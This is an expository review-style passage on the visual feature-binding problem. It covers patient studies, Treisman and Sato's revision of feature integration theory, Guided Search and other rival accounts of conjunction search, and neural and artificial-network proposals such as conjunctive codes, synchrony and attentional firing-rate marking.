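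### Patients with damage to both parietal lobes

If people need to select a location to join features, someone who can't represent locations should make binding errors even without a distracting task or a brief display. Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman (1995) and Robertson and colleagues (1997) tested this with R.M., a patient with damage to the parietal and occipital lobes (towards the back of the head) on both sides of the brain. He had *Bálint's syndrome*, in which people are typically aware of only one object at a time.

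*The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception* describes how R.M., when shown a yellow square and a blue triangle, might report a yellow triangle. He couldn't say where objects were, even when he stared at them. In tests with pairs of coloured letters, he gave one letter the other's colour on 23 percent of trials, even when he could look for up to 10 seconds. He could still search for a single feature fairly well, but found conjunction search very difficult.

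This fits the theory closely. R.M.'s feature maps seem to have worked, since he could detect individual features, but the damage had disrupted the map of locations he needed to join them. He made these errors even with long viewing times, so illusory conjunctions don't occur only when people have too little time to see the display. Crowding in peripheral vision is also a less likely explanation, because he was free to look straight at the letters.

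The evidence is limited because much of it comes from one person with extensive brain damage. Conjunction search might also be hard for someone who sees only one object at a time, even if they join each object's features correctly. His relatively good feature search suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, but feature search may just be easier for him.

Other patients with Bálint's syndrome have different difficulties. *Seeing without a Scene* describes a man who could report either the shape or the colour of an object, but not both, and could read a word but not name the colour of its ink. A woman who saw an opaque yellow water jug called it a "pitcher of lemonade". She recognised the jug and the colour, but apparently inferred that the yellow was the liquid inside. Both cases suggest a problem with joining features, but neither involved exchanging features between two objects, as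 R.M.'s reports did.

### The 1990 revision

During the 1980s, several researchers found conjunction searches that were much faster than the theory allowed. For instance, people could easily find a moving X among moving O's and stationary X's. Treisman and Sato confirmed that such searches could be fast, using bars that differed clearly in colour, size, orientation or direction of movement. After practice, each extra bar added only 7 to 12 ms to the search time when the target was present, depending on the pair of dimensions.

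They proposed that people can use the feature maps to suppress distractors. Suppose the target is a red vertical bar among green vertical and red horizontal ones. The green map reduces activity on the master map wherever there is a green bar, and the horizontal map does the same for horizontal bars. Every distractor is green or horizontal, so only the target's location keeps its full activity. If the suppression is complete, attention can go straight to the target. If it is partial, people still have to scan the display, but they can check several weakened distractors at once.

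This revision relaxes the assumption that the visual system can't find where two feature maps overlap. It can find a red vertical target by suppressing everything green and everything horizontal across the whole display at once. Attention still joins the target's features, but it no longer has to visit most of the distractors first. The revision also explains why searching for a T among L's stays slow. Both letters are made of the same two bars, so suppressing a feature of the L's would also suppress the T.

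The most striking support comes from the search rates. Treisman and Sato estimated the time per item by combining the slopes from trials with and without a target, averaged over 18 people. They could predict this time by adding a fixed amount for each dimension: 6.5 ms for size, 7.5 ms for colour, 15 ms for motion and 21.5 ms for orientation.

| Features of the target | Predicted time per item | Observed time per item |
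|---|---|---|
| Colour and size | 14.0 ms | 14.4 ms |
| Size and motion | 21.5 ms | 21.4 ms |
| Colour and motion | 22.5 ms | 21.7 ms |
| Size and orientation | 28.0 ms | 27.5 ms |
| Colour and orientation | 29.0 ms | 29.5 ms |
| Motion and orientation | 36.5 ms | 36.4 ms |

If people found the targets with special detectors for each combination, there would be no reason for the times to add up in this way. The pattern also counts against a simpler strategy, in which people ignore one set of distractors and look for a single odd feature among the rest, because the time should then depend mainly on the feature they used to divide the display. The fit is slightly less impressive than it looks, since Treisman and Sato fitted four parameters to six results, but errors of less than 1 ms are still hard to dismiss.

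In another experiment, eight people searched among the same two kinds of distractor throughout, for example large pink bars tilted left and small green bars tilted right. The target could be any of the six other combinations of these features. Each additional bar added 7.4 ms on average to the search time when people knew the target in advance and 24.2 ms when they didn't. If they had been able to recognise and reject the two familiar distractors as wholes, knowing the target wouldn't have mattered. The search times were close to what Treisman and Sato expected if people tried one possible target after another, suppressing a different pair of features each time.

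These results don't show whether people suppress the distractors' features or boost the target's, as in a rival account called guided search. Treisman and Sato tried to separate the two by having people search for a green bar tilted at 27 degrees among green bars at 63 degrees and grey bars at 27. They then replaced half of the distractors with vertical green bars and pink bars at 27 degrees, which looked less like the target. If people were boosting green and 27 degrees, this should have worked at least as well as before, but the time per added bar rose from 17.1 to 23.3 ms when the target was present. They expected this increase if people had to suppress four features instead of two.

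Dent and colleagues point out that the new bars also changed how the display formed groups, which could have slowed the search without any suppression. They also describe an experiment by Friedman-Hill and Wolfe that had the opposite result. People did much worse when they had to select two colours and reject one than when they had to select one and reject two. Treisman and Sato themselves said there was little evidence for suppression over boosting and thought that people might use both. Dent and colleagues do see one advantage of suppression for binding features. Boosting red and vertical also strengthens every distractor with one of these features, which could make illusory conjunctions more likely, whereas suppression weakens the distractors and leaves fewer features to join wrongly.

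## Whether binding is what makes conjunction search hard

Treisman and Sato could not rule out that people boost the target's features instead of suppressing the distractors'. Boosting is the basis of *Guided Search*, the best-known rival to feature integration theory. In this model, attention still has to bind each object's features, but people find some conjunctions quickly because attention reaches the target early. Other rival theories attribute slow conjunction searches to the similarity of the items or the limits of peripheral vision, with no special binding step. If one of these theories is right, a steep search slope is poor evidence about binding.

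### Guided Search

Jeremy Wolfe, Kyle Cave and Susan Franzel proposed the Guided Search model in 1989, and *Guided Search 6.0* (Wolfe, 2021) describes its sixth version. In the model, the feature maps send signals to a *priority map*, which adds them up at each location. Attention goes to the location with the highest total and binds the features there, and the visual system checks whether the item is the target. If it isn't, the visual system suppresses that location and attention moves to the one with the next highest total.

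Some of the signals are *bottom-up*, giving priority to items that differ from their neighbours. Others are *top-down*, giving priority to items with a feature the person is looking for. The 2021 version adds signals from recent searches, rewards and the layout of a scene (people look for a sheep on the ground, not in the sky).

Suppose someone is looking for a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical ones. Each feature an item shares with the target adds 1 to its priority, and random noise in the visual system raises or lowers the total.

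| Item | Colour signal | Orientation signal | Noise | Priority | Priority if the signals are half as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red vertical (target) | 1 | 1 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Red horizontal A | 1 | 0 | +0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Red horizontal B | 1 | 0 | +0.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Green vertical C | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Green vertical D | 0 | 1 | +0.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Attention goes to B first, rejects it, and finds the target on the second check. With signals half as strong, attention visits B and D before the target. With no signals, the same noise would put the target last. Without noise, the target would score 2 and every distractor 1, so attention would go straight to the target however many bars there were. In this model, search therefore shifts gradually from serial to pop-out as guidance improves.

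The search for a 2 among 5's has almost no guidance, because both digits consist of the same bars. Wolfe gives slopes of 43 ms per item with the target present and 95 ms with it absent. In the same data set, the target-present slope for red vertical bars was only 9.2 ms per item. If checking a bar takes as long as checking a digit, which is uncertain, people checked only about a fifth as many bars as digits. The difference between the target-present slopes would then come from the number of items people had to bind, not from the difficulty of binding each one.

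The slope depends on how often the visual system can start on a new item, so it doesn't measure how long binding takes either. Similarly, you can't tell from the rate at which cars leave a factory how long it takes to build one. In the 2021 version, attention selects about 20 items per second, or one every 50 ms, but binding and recognising an item takes more than 150 ms, so at least three items must be in progress at once.

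Guidance is also much coarser than perception. People can see that a line is half a degree off vertical, but a line has to differ from its neighbours by roughly 10 to 15 degrees before the difference attracts attention. This helps explain why laboratories got such different results for conjunctions. Dent and colleagues note that Wolfe, Cave and Franzel found efficient searches for conjunctions of colour and orientation when the differences in both were large enough.

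Alternatively, people may use one feature at a time. They might first select the red lines and then look for the odd orientation among them, which would turn a conjunction search into two feature searches. Utochkin and colleagues tested this by making the lines hard to separate into groups. In the standard condition of their first experiment, 12 people looked for, for example, a steep red line among steep blue and flat red ones. In another condition, the distractors varied smoothly from blue to red and from steep to flat, with the steeper lines always bluer. Many of the lines were therefore purple, which should make it harder to select only the red ones.

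Blurring the groups did not affect the efficiency of the conjunction search. But it made feature search less efficient, and it slowed people who knew the target's colour but had to work out which orientation was the odd one. This is good evidence that people can use two known features at the same time, since the same blurring hurt performance when they could use only one.

In a recent brain study, *Guided visual search is associated with target boosting and distractor suppression* (2025), people looked for a yellow or cyan T among L's in both colours. In some blocks they knew the target's colour in advance. The experimenters made the items flicker too fast to notice and measured how strongly the brain responded to each colour. When people knew the target's colour, early visual areas responded more to it and less to the other colour, starting about 200 ms after the display appeared. Both boosting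 and suppression therefore seem to occur, at least for colour.

The priority map guides attention to locations with high totals, but it doesn't solve the binding problem. Although a high total is a sign that red and vertical are in the same place, a total of 1 could come from a red horizontal bar or a green vertical one, so the map doesn't record which features an item has. Wolfe can therefore accept that conjunction searches are often fast and still hold that people need attention to bind features.

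### Similarity between items

Duncan and Humphreys (1989), in *Visual search and stimulus similarity*, rejected the distinctions between serial and parallel search and between feature and conjunction search. They proposed that any search gets harder as the target resembles the distractors more and as the distractors resemble one another less. Chapman and Störmer (2022) describe the resulting "search surface", on which efficiency rises steadily as the target and distractors become less alike.

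To see how this would make conjunction search harder, we can count the dimensions on which items differ. The target is a red vertical bar in both rows of the next table.

| Distractors | Differences between target and distractors | Difference between the two kinds of distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Green vertical, green horizontal (feature search) | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Green vertical, red horizontal (conjunction search) | 1 and 1 | 2 |

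In a conjunction display, the target is on average more similar to the distractors than in a feature display, and the distractors are less similar to each other. Similarity alone therefore predicts that conjunction search will be harder.

In the proposed mechanism, as Dent and colleagues explain it, items compete for attention, and each gains or loses weight depending on how well it matches a template of the target. Items that look alike also form groups, and when one member loses weight, the others do too. A viewer can therefore reject uniform distractors all at once, but has to reject mixed ones bit by bit.

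If the similarity account is right, a search can be hard even when a single feature is enough to find the target. Duncan (1989), in *Boundary conditions on parallel processing in human vision*, tested the theory with patches of colour, which have no shapes to combine with the colours. A search that requires people to combine parts should also be easy if the distractors are uniform and different enough from the target. Dent and colleagues cite a case in which Duncan and Humphreys found efficient search for an L among T's, although searches with these letters are usually slow. This is difficult to explain if combining the bars of each letter always takes time. Turning the distractor letters in different directions should make the search harder, because they would no longer form one group.

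Treisman and Gelade's experiment with ellipses provides one objection to the similarity account. Search among the ellipses was slow, but search time did not rise linearly with the number of items, as it did in conjunction search. However, the ellipses differed only in size, so the result doesn't show that similarity plays no part in slowing conjunction search.

A more serious objection is that similarity is hard to define independently of search. Wolfe describes two searches for a tilted line. People find a line tilted 10 degrees left of vertical among lines tilted 50 degrees left and right more easily than a line tilted 10 degrees right among lines tilted 30 degrees left and 70 degrees right. The target differs from the distractors by 40 and 60 degrees in both displays, but it is the only steep line in the first and just the steepest in the second. If we have to adjust our measure of similarity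 each time a search turns out easier than expected, the theory explains very little.

The blurred displays used by Utochkin and colleagues are another difficulty for the theory. Distractors that range smoothly from blue to red are more varied and form less distinct groups, so the theory seems to predict a slower conjunction search, but the search did not become less efficient. Supporters could reply that intermediate distractors are also less similar to the target than the most similar ones they replaced on each dimension, and that the two effects cancelled out. Testing this reply would require a measure of similarity fixed before the experiment.

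The theory also does not fully remove the need for binding. To give an item weight for being both red and vertical, the visual system has to register that both features belong to the same item. Duncan and Humphreys avoid a *separate* binding stage during search, but they seem to assume that something has already assigned features to items. Dent and colleagues cite a demonstration by Found that people can reject groups of distractors that differ from other items only in how the same features combine. Treisman and Sato's suppression would not allow this, because it works on each dimension independently.

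### Linear separability

People find an orange square easily among yellow squares or among red ones, but less easily among a mixture of the two. In the mixture, orange lies between the distractor colours, so no straight line through colour space can put orange on one side and both distractors on the other. Psychologists call such a target not *linearly separable* from its distractors. Stefanie Becker's work on relative features suggests one reason the mixture is harder. People can look for the yellowest item among red squares and the reddest item among yellow squares, but neither rule picks out the orange square in the mixture.

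Wolfe points out that people can still guide attention to orange in the mixture, and that the contrast between the red and yellow distractors may itself add noise. Buetti and colleagues have since argued that performance in the two simple searches is enough to predict performance in the mixed one. If they are right, linear separability describes certain displays but does not add to the difficulty of searching them.

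Linear separability is still useful for deciding what a conjunction search requires. If we score red and vertical as 1 and green and horizontal as 0, the target in the earlier example is at (1, 1) and the distractors are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A line where the two scores add up to 1.5 separates the target from the distractors, so the standard conjunction target is linearly separable. A system that only added the two scores at each location could detect the target, even though it couldn't tell the two kinds of distractor apart.

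Now suppose the person has to report either a red vertical bar or a green horizontal one, among red horizontal and green vertical distractors. The possible targets are at (1, 1) and (0, 0), and no straight line can separate both of them from the distractors. The targets' signals add up to 2 and 0, while every distractor's add up to 1. Changing how colour and orientation are weighted doesn't help. This task needs something closer to a record of which colour goes with which orientation, as the two pictures of squares and circles did. It would be a stricter test of binding than the search researchers normally use.

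### The limits of peripheral vision

People see much less detail away from the centre of gaze, and crowding is stronger there. Ruth Rosenholtz and colleagues attribute most of the variation in search difficulty to these limits. In their model, as *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* (Rentzeperis, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2014) explains, the visual system divides the scene into overlapping regions that become larger with distance from the centre of gaze. It keeps only *summary statistics* for each region, such as the average colour or the mix of orientations, rather than a list of objects.

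Search is easy if the statistics of a region with the target differ clearly from those of a region with only distractors, because the eyes can then go straight to the target. If the statistics are too similar, people have to move their eyes until they are looking close enough to the target to identify it. In this model, feature binding depends little on top-down attention.

Counting features shows how the visual system could miss a conjunction. In a region with only red horizontal and green vertical bars, each bar is either red or vertical but not both, so the number of red bars plus the number of vertical bars equals the total number of bars. Replacing one of these distractors with the target, a red vertical bar, raises the sum by one. In a region of 4 bars the sum rises from 4 to 5, an increase of 25 percent, but in a region of 20 bars it rises from 20 to 21, an increase of 5 percent. If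 the visual system can only estimate such quantities roughly, it will miss the target in the larger region.

The loss depends on which statistics the visual system keeps. If it measured orientation separately for the red parts of each region, a region without the target would contain no vertical red, and the target would be much easier to notice. Rosenholtz has suggested that the visual system may compute the statistics within colour bands, perhaps with correlations across them. In that case the model already includes some binding, and conjunction search is hard only when pooling destroys the information.

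In 2017, Johan Hulleman and Christian Olivers made the more radical proposal that the basic unit of search is the *fixation*, a pause between eye movements, rather than the individual item. In their account, people process everything within a *functional visual field* in parallel during each fixation, and this field is smaller when the target is harder to distinguish.

Suppose each fixation lasts 250 ms and the eyes never return to the same place. If the functional visual field holds one item, each additional item adds 250 ms to the search when the target is absent and about 125 ms when it is present. If the field holds five items, the slopes fall to 50 and 25 ms per item, and if it holds 25, they fall to 10 and 5 ms. This model produces slopes ranging from steep to near pop-out, with a two-to-one ratio between target-absent and target-present slopes, without item-by-item checking. Hulleman,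 Lund and Skarratt (2019), in *Medium versus difficult visual search*, argue that changing the size of this field can also produce qualitatively different patterns of performance.

According to Guided Search, a person who knows the target's orientation should be able to ignore items with the wrong orientations. But Wolfe cites evidence from Hulleman and colleagues that orientation can fail to guide attention and sometimes makes search less efficient. Wolfe accepts this as a limit on any simple rule for guidance.

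Wolfe's main reply is that eye movements and crowding can't explain all slow searches. The digits in the search for a 2 among 5's were large and far enough apart to avoid most crowding, yet the search was slow. Similar slopes occur when people keep their eyes still. Eckstein controlled for both eye movements and crowding, and also found that conjunctions were harder to find than features.

This seems enough to show that eye movements aren't the only reason conjunction search is harder than feature search. Peripheral vision may still contribute in ordinary displays, where items are at many different distances from the centre of gaze. The sixth version of Guided Search includes three kinds of functional visual field, so the two sides now disagree mainly about how much the limits of peripheral vision explain and whether people still select individual items during a fixation.

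### Whether there is anything to bind

In 2012 the psychologist Vincent Di Lollo called the feature-binding problem "ill-posed" because it rests on the assumption that the brain codes features separately. If neurons respond to colour and orientation together from the start, there may be no separate features for attention to join. Wolfe replied in *The binding problem lives on* (2012). In the 2021 version of Guided Search, attention still has to bind an item's features before a person can recognise the item.

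There is good evidence that the same cells in early vision code both colour and orientation. Rentzeperis and colleagues review recordings from V1 and V2, the first two visual areas of the cortex, that showed no correlation between a cell's selectivity for colour and its selectivity for orientation. If different cells coded the two features, the cells most selective for one should have been the least selective for the other.

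Experiments on perception support the same conclusion. In one that Rentzeperis and colleagues describe, a colour and an orientation alternated in step with each other, and people reported which colour went with which orientation. When the two were in different places, people reached 75 percent accuracy only at rates below 3 cycles per second. When they were in the same place, people could do this more than six times faster, which implies that pairing took around 50 ms. Despite this speed, the result doesn't show that people could pair features without attention, because they knew where to look.

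In *Preview of partial stimulus information in search prioritizes features and conjunctions*, Hannus, Bekkering and Cornelissen (2019) looked for joint coding of colour and orientation during search. Six people had to move their eyes to a target among 13 bars. The experimenters first adjusted the colours and tilts so that each person would find a target defined by either feature alone about 70 percent of the time. In the conjunction search, people looked at a bar of the correct colour on 76 percent of trials but at one of the correct orientation on only 52 percent. If the two features were coded independently, accuracy for orientation should have stayed near 70 percent.

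The experimenters then showed part of the display in advance. Coloured bars that all had the same tilt improved performance, and grey bars with the correct tilts made it worse. In a second experiment, coloured discs at the same locations hardly helped. The discs showed which locations had the target's colour, just as the coloured bars did, so remembering those locations can't alone explain why the bars helped. Hannus and colleagues concluded that the search used neurons tuned to combinations of colour and orientation, probably in V1. The first experiment had a small sample. The differences between bars were also close to the limit of what people could see, so the result may not extend to displays with obvious colours and tilts.

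In *Non-binding relationship between visual features*, Rangelov and Zeki (2014) concluded nearly the opposite, that binding need not happen even when a person attends to an object. People saw a single bar and reported its colour or orientation, and accuracy for one feature was independent of accuracy for the other. But there was no other object to confuse the bar with. Separate sources of noise could make errors in the two features independent even if the visual system always assigned both features to the bar.

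Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, make the most detailed recent case against the traditional binding problem. They argue that the visual cortex represents combinations that tend to occur together in nature, such as the colour and texture of a fruit, and that psychologists created the problem by assuming separate modules. As part of their evidence, they cite a study in which they and their colleagues tested more than 300 stroke patients on eight visual properties, including colour, shape, orientation and motion. Difficulty with a property was not consistently related to damage in a particular brain region, even for motion and the area usually associated with it. The study did link damage in V1 and V2 to loss of part of the visual field, so its methods could detect at least some effects of lesion location.

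They also re-examine the patients who supposedly lost the ability to perceive only one feature. L.M., known for being unable to see motion, also had trouble with some two-dimensional shapes and with copying complex figures. M.S., known for losing colour vision, also had difficulty recognising objects and faces. This weakens the first premise of feature integration theory, which rested partly on evidence from such patients.

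The brain may still have a binding problem, since Taylor and Xu found that the same brain regions encode colour and form but generally not their combinations. A viewer also can't use natural co-occurrence to work out which colour belongs to which object when both pairings are common. For example, Scholte and de Haan introduce the problem with a red car and a blue bicycle, but cars and bicycles both come in red and blue.

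Their argument that artificial networks avoid the problem is weak for a similar reason. They claim that a deep network never separates an object's features and so never has to rejoin them. But at the 2026 Vision Sciences Society symposium, Taylor and Xu reported that colour and form became increasingly conjunctive in the later layers of image-recognition networks, unlike in the human ventral pathway. We may therefore learn little from a network's success about what the brain needs. Some artificial systems also make binding errors, as did the model that described a triangle with an X inside it.

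A neuron that responds to a combination of features can still give an ambiguous signal. The 2026 review *Visual attention* describes a neuron in V4, a later visual area, that responds strongly to a red vertical bar. When a second, less preferred bar is also in the part of the scene the neuron covers, and the animal attends to neither, the neuron responds at an intermediate rate. If the animal attends to the red vertical bar, the neuron fires almost as though the other bar were absent. Joint coding reduces the number of features that could be assigned to the wrong object, but attention still helps when several objects are in the part of the scene one neuron covers.

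Two other talks at the Vision Sciences Society symposium suggest that joining features can fail in specific ways. Ana Chica and colleagues found that brain activity in the occipital, parietal and frontal regions was more strongly coupled when people combined colours and shapes correctly than when they combined them incorrectly. Seda Karakose-Akbiyik and Alfonso Caramazza described DH, a patient with *neglect*, a condition in which people fail to notice things on one side. DH could report the colour, orientation and location of shapes on the left half of objects without being aware of the shapes themselves. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every feature reaches awareness as part of a ready-made object. However, the brain-activity result is a correlation, and stronger coupling could reflect clearer perception in general.

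### Predictions that separate the accounts

All these accounts predict that conjunctions will usually be harder to find than single features, so finding another steep conjunction slope would not show which account is right. They differ more in what they predict will make the difficulty grow or disappear.

| Account | Distinctive prediction | Relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature integration | People should report absent combinations when other items supply the features | Observed, though memory and crowding explain some cases |
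| Guided Search | Two known features should help simultaneously, even without clear groups | Observed by Utochkin and colleagues |
| Similarity | More varied distractors should slow even a search that needs no binding | Observed in feature search, but not in the blurred conjunction displays |
| Peripheral vision | The conjunction cost should largely vanish when items are equally visible and the eyes stay still | Eckstein still found a cost |
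| Natural co-occurrence | Familiar combinations should be easier than arbitrary ones with equally distinct features | The standard displays of coloured bars can't test this |

People can guess that a banana is yellow. To test the last prediction, an experimenter would therefore have to include blue bananas and yellow objects of other shapes, and check whether people find a yellow banana faster or are just more willing to report one.

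Training can also help separate the accounts. Treisman and Gelade's two practised observers still took longer to search with every added letter. But at the Vision Sciences Society symposium, Peter Tse, Sebastian Frank and colleagues reported that practice can flatten the slopes for conjunction search until it resembles pop-out. The symposium's organisers took this as a challenge to the view that people can register only elementary features before they attend.

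Tse and colleagues found that the improvement from practising conjunction search transferred to new locations, sizes and orientations, and even to unpractised conjunctions. If practice had created a detector for one combination, such as red and vertical, people should have improved mainly at finding that combination. A more general skill, such as using two features to guide attention or rejecting distractors in larger groups, would explain the transfer more easily. To test for a new detector, experimenters could train people on one conjunction and then see whether it attracts their attention when they are looking for something else.

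## How a brain or a network could record which features belong together

If someone can tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle, the two pictures must put the brain in different states. Researchers disagree about what the difference is. The debate about visual search leaves this question open, since it is largely about when people bind features and how much attention this takes. Engineers have built several of the proposed answers into artificial networks.

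*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) divides the problem into three parts. *Segregation* means working out which parts of the input form an object. *Representation* means keeping each object's features apart from those of other objects. *Composition* means using the separated objects, for example to work out whether two have the same colour. Most of the proposals deal mainly with representation, and critics often object that they assume something else has already done the segregation.

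### One unit for each combination

The most direct solution is a *conjunctive code*, which has a separate unit for each combination of features. A unit can be a neuron, a group of neurons or a number in an artificial network. Representing the two pictures takes four units, one each for red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Each picture activates a different pair of units, so nothing has to join the features afterwards. A *compositional code* uses the same parts to represent a feature in every object that has it, so one "red" unit responds to both red squares and red circles. Without some addition, this code only lists the features present and doesn't record which ones belong together.

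A conjunctive code needs a separate unit for each combination of features. Four dimensions with 10 values each give 10,000 combinations, and adding a fifth raises the number to 100,000. A compositional code needs only 50 units for the same five dimensions, one for each value. Researchers call the rapid growth in the number of combinations the *combinatorial explosion*, and it was the main reason they looked for alternatives to conjunctive codes.

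The combinatorial explosion becomes more serious as the number of feature dimensions grows. Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, put the density of the cortex at about 100,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. At one neuron per combination, five dimensions would fit into one cubic millimetre, but ten would need 10 billion neurons, or about 100 cubic centimetres, before counting the copies needed for different parts of the scene. Velik describes a calculation by Ghose and Maunsell, who estimated how many neurons the visual cortex would need to represent everything people can visually distinguish and concluded that the explosion is not really a problem.

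Learning seems to be a bigger difficulty. A brain would need examples of each combination to build the right unit, or genes that specified the wiring in advance, and some units might then go unused for decades until their combination appeared. Yet people can see a blue zebra the first time they encounter one. A conjunctive code also makes objects hard to compare. Greff and colleagues point out that features specific to each object have no common format. The units for red squares and red circles share no part that stands for red, so whatever a network learns about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

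A version with fewer units would represent only pairs of features. Five dimensions with 10 values each form 10 pairs of dimensions, each with 100 combinations, so 1,000 units would be enough. But pairs don't always determine which objects are present. Suppose one scene has a large red square, a small red circle, a small blue square and a large blue circle, and another has the same four objects with every size reversed. Both scenes contain every possible pairing of colour with shape, size with colour and size with shape. The pair units would respond identically to both scenes, even though the scenes have no object in common.

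Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, thinks the brain uses conjunctive units for some groupings and a flexible process for the rest. A conjunctive unit such as a neuron that responds to zebras codes for a head, legs and stripes that go together, but it doesn't indicate which lines in a particular picture belong to the zebra. Someone would need to know that to trace the zebra's outline.

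### Features at the same place

A second way to avoid needing a unit for every combination of features is to link features by location. The visual system could have a colour map and a shape map of the same scene, with red and square at one position and blue and circle at another. With 100 positions, coding 50 features separately takes 5,000 units, while coding every combination at every position takes 10 million. Shadlen and Movshon think the brain probably uses location to link colour to orientation, because many visual areas are already laid out as maps. They add that nobody has shown how the brain then recognises the combination. In feature integration theory, it does so by attending to one position at a time.

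The scheme works only if the maps are fine enough to separate the objects. A neuron's *receptive field* is the part of the scene it responds to, and these fields get larger at later stages of the visual system. If the square and the circle fall in different fields, their features stay separate. If one field covers both, then red, blue, square and circle all have the same location, which no longer indicates which color goes with which shape.

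Large receptive fields let an animal recognise a square wherever it appears. But von der Malsburg explains in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function* that if the visual system discards position separately for each feature, it also discards the information about which features were together. To keep that information, it would have to bind features before the fields become large, or use attention to limit a large field to one object, as when a V4 neuron responds to an attended bar as though a second bar were absent.

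Location also can't separate objects that overlap. Shadlen and Movshon illustrate this with a pile of four arrows, in which two neighbouring lines have the same colour and line up exactly but belong to different arrows. To bind the parts of an arrow, the visual system has to work out which surface is in front, and nearness can mislead it. When an object moves, its features change position on the map, so something has to keep track of the object. Location still takes few resources to use as an index, and some trained vision-language models appear to use it as one.

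### Neurons that fire together

Von der Malsburg (1981), in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, proposed that the timing of neurons' firing could show which features belong together. A neuron's firing rate would still show how strongly its feature is present, but neurons responding to the same object would fire at the same time. For the red square and blue circle, the red and square neurons might both fire at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds, and the blue and circle neurons at 12, 37 and 62. For a red circle and blue square, each neuron would fire just as often, but the red neurons would fire with the circle neurons and the blue neurons with the square neurons.

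In the original theory, connections between neurons switch rapidly on and off depending on how closely the neurons' signals are correlated, so neurons that fire together can briefly work as a group. This is appealing because the brain can use neurons it already has to represent a combination of features it has never encountered.

Synchronised firing can keep only a few groups of features separate, because they all have to fit into one cycle. The rhythms repeat about 40 times a second, or every 25 ms. If neurons count as synchronised when they fire within 5 to 10 ms of each other, one cycle has room for two to five separate objects. Two red objects are a further problem, because the red neurons would have to fire in time with both groups.

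The idea became popular because of evidence from Gray, Singer and colleagues, who recorded from the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats in 1989. They compared activity at pairs of sites about 7 millimetres apart. The correlation was strongest when one long bar crossed both receptive fields, weaker when two separate bars moved in the same direction, and weakest when the bars moved in opposite directions. The theory predicts this result if the cat's visual system treats the long bar as one object.

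Shadlen and Movshon were not persuaded, partly because the 1989 paper showed this pattern in only two cases, and partly because a long bar also stimulates the neurons between the two sites, which could itself increase the correlation. Their main objection is that synchrony could only signal a binding. Some other process would have to work out that the red and the square belong together before it could make the neurons fire in synchrony. Synchrony is thus a proposal about what Greff and colleagues call representation, and it leaves what they call segregation unexplained.

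They also doubt that a neuron could detect such a signal. Suppose a neuron has 10 inputs, each firing 10 times a second at random. After any one spike (a single firing), the chance that at least three more arrive within 5 ms is 1.4 percent, so four spikes that close together would be meaningful. But a cortical neuron has thousands of inputs and receives several hundred spikes for each one it emits. With 300 inputs firing at the same rate, an average of 15 spikes would arrive by chance every 5 ms, and a few synchronised ones would be very hard to pick out. A neuron that responded only when a particular set of inputs fired together would in effect be a conjunctive unit, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

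Shadlen and Movshon suggested a direct test, in which a monkey picks out one of several overlapping arrows while experimenters record from neurons that respond to different parts of the arrows. Later experiments came close to this. Roelfsema, who had earlier studied synchrony in cats with Singer, describes a task in which monkeys mentally traced one of two curves to find where to look next. Neurons responding to the same curve were no more synchronised than neurons responding to different curves. The correlations were only about 0.01, and one monkey showed none. *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) similarly reports that synchrony in MT, an area that responds to motion, depended little on whether features belonged together.

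Roelfsema adds that fast synchrony disappears over a few millimetres of cortex, while the neurons that respond to a giraffe's head and legs can be centimetres apart. Histed and Maunsell used light to trigger activity in the V1 of mice, either in a short burst or spread over 100 ms. The mice detected both equally well when the total number of spikes was the same. This suggests that synchronised spikes don't have much extra effect on other parts of the brain, at least for simple detection.

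Together, these results make it unlikely that fast synchrony is the brain's general way of binding visual features. They are a weaker test of a more modest hypothesis that von der Malsburg also considered, because the monkeys in the tracing experiments knew their task well. In that hypothesis, the brain uses timing temporarily in unfamiliar situations and later builds dedicated circuits for the combinations that prove useful. Medical Xpress' *How does our brain create a coherent image* (2023) quotes Roelfsema as saying that many scientists still believe in the synchrony theory.

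Engineers can imitate synchrony without simulating spikes by using units whose values are complex numbers, which have both a size and an angle. The size shows how strongly a feature is present, and the angle shows which object it belongs to. For a red square and a blue circle, the red and square units could have an angle of 0 degrees, and the blue and circle units 180. If the circle were red as well, the red unit would need both angles, and two equal signals at those angles add to zero. Greff and colleagues list small families of networks that used such units successfully, including some that learned by the usual gradient-based methods. But the units need special activation functions and are difficult to combine with mainstream designs, and the standard vision transformer doesn't have them.

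### Neurons that fire more

Roelfsema proposes that the brain marks the features of one object by raising the firing rates of all the neurons that respond to them. If a person attends to the red square in a picture of a red square and a blue circle, the red and square neurons fire more strongly than the blue and circle neurons. If the square is blue and the circle is red, attending to the square raises the activity of the blue neurons instead of the red ones. As in feature integration theory, attention binds the features, but here it spreads through an object and is not confined to a window at one location.

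The drawback is that the brain can mark only one object at a time. This hardly matters with just a red square and a blue circle, since the features left unmarked must belong to the other object. But if there is also a green triangle, attending to the red square leaves blue, green, circle and triangle unmarked, and the visual system has to attend again to sort them out. In principle, the brain could use a different level of firing for each object, but Roelfsema thinks it would be hard for other brain areas to read only the second-highest level.

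Curve tracing gives the proposal its best support. Neurons in V1 that respond to the target curve fire more than those that respond to the distracting one, and the extra activity starts at one end of the target curve and travels along it. People also take longer to trace longer curves, and they trace several curves one at a time. The extra activity spreads between neurons that respond to connected, aligned or similarly coloured lines, which gives at least part of an answer to the segregation problem.

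There is also causal evidence from Kirchberger and colleagues, who used light to silence V1 in mice. When they silenced it from the start, the mice were largely unable to see the displays. When they waited until just after the initial response, the mice could still detect a striped patch on a plain grey background but could no longer separate a textured figure from a textured background. The later activity therefore seems necessary for this separation.

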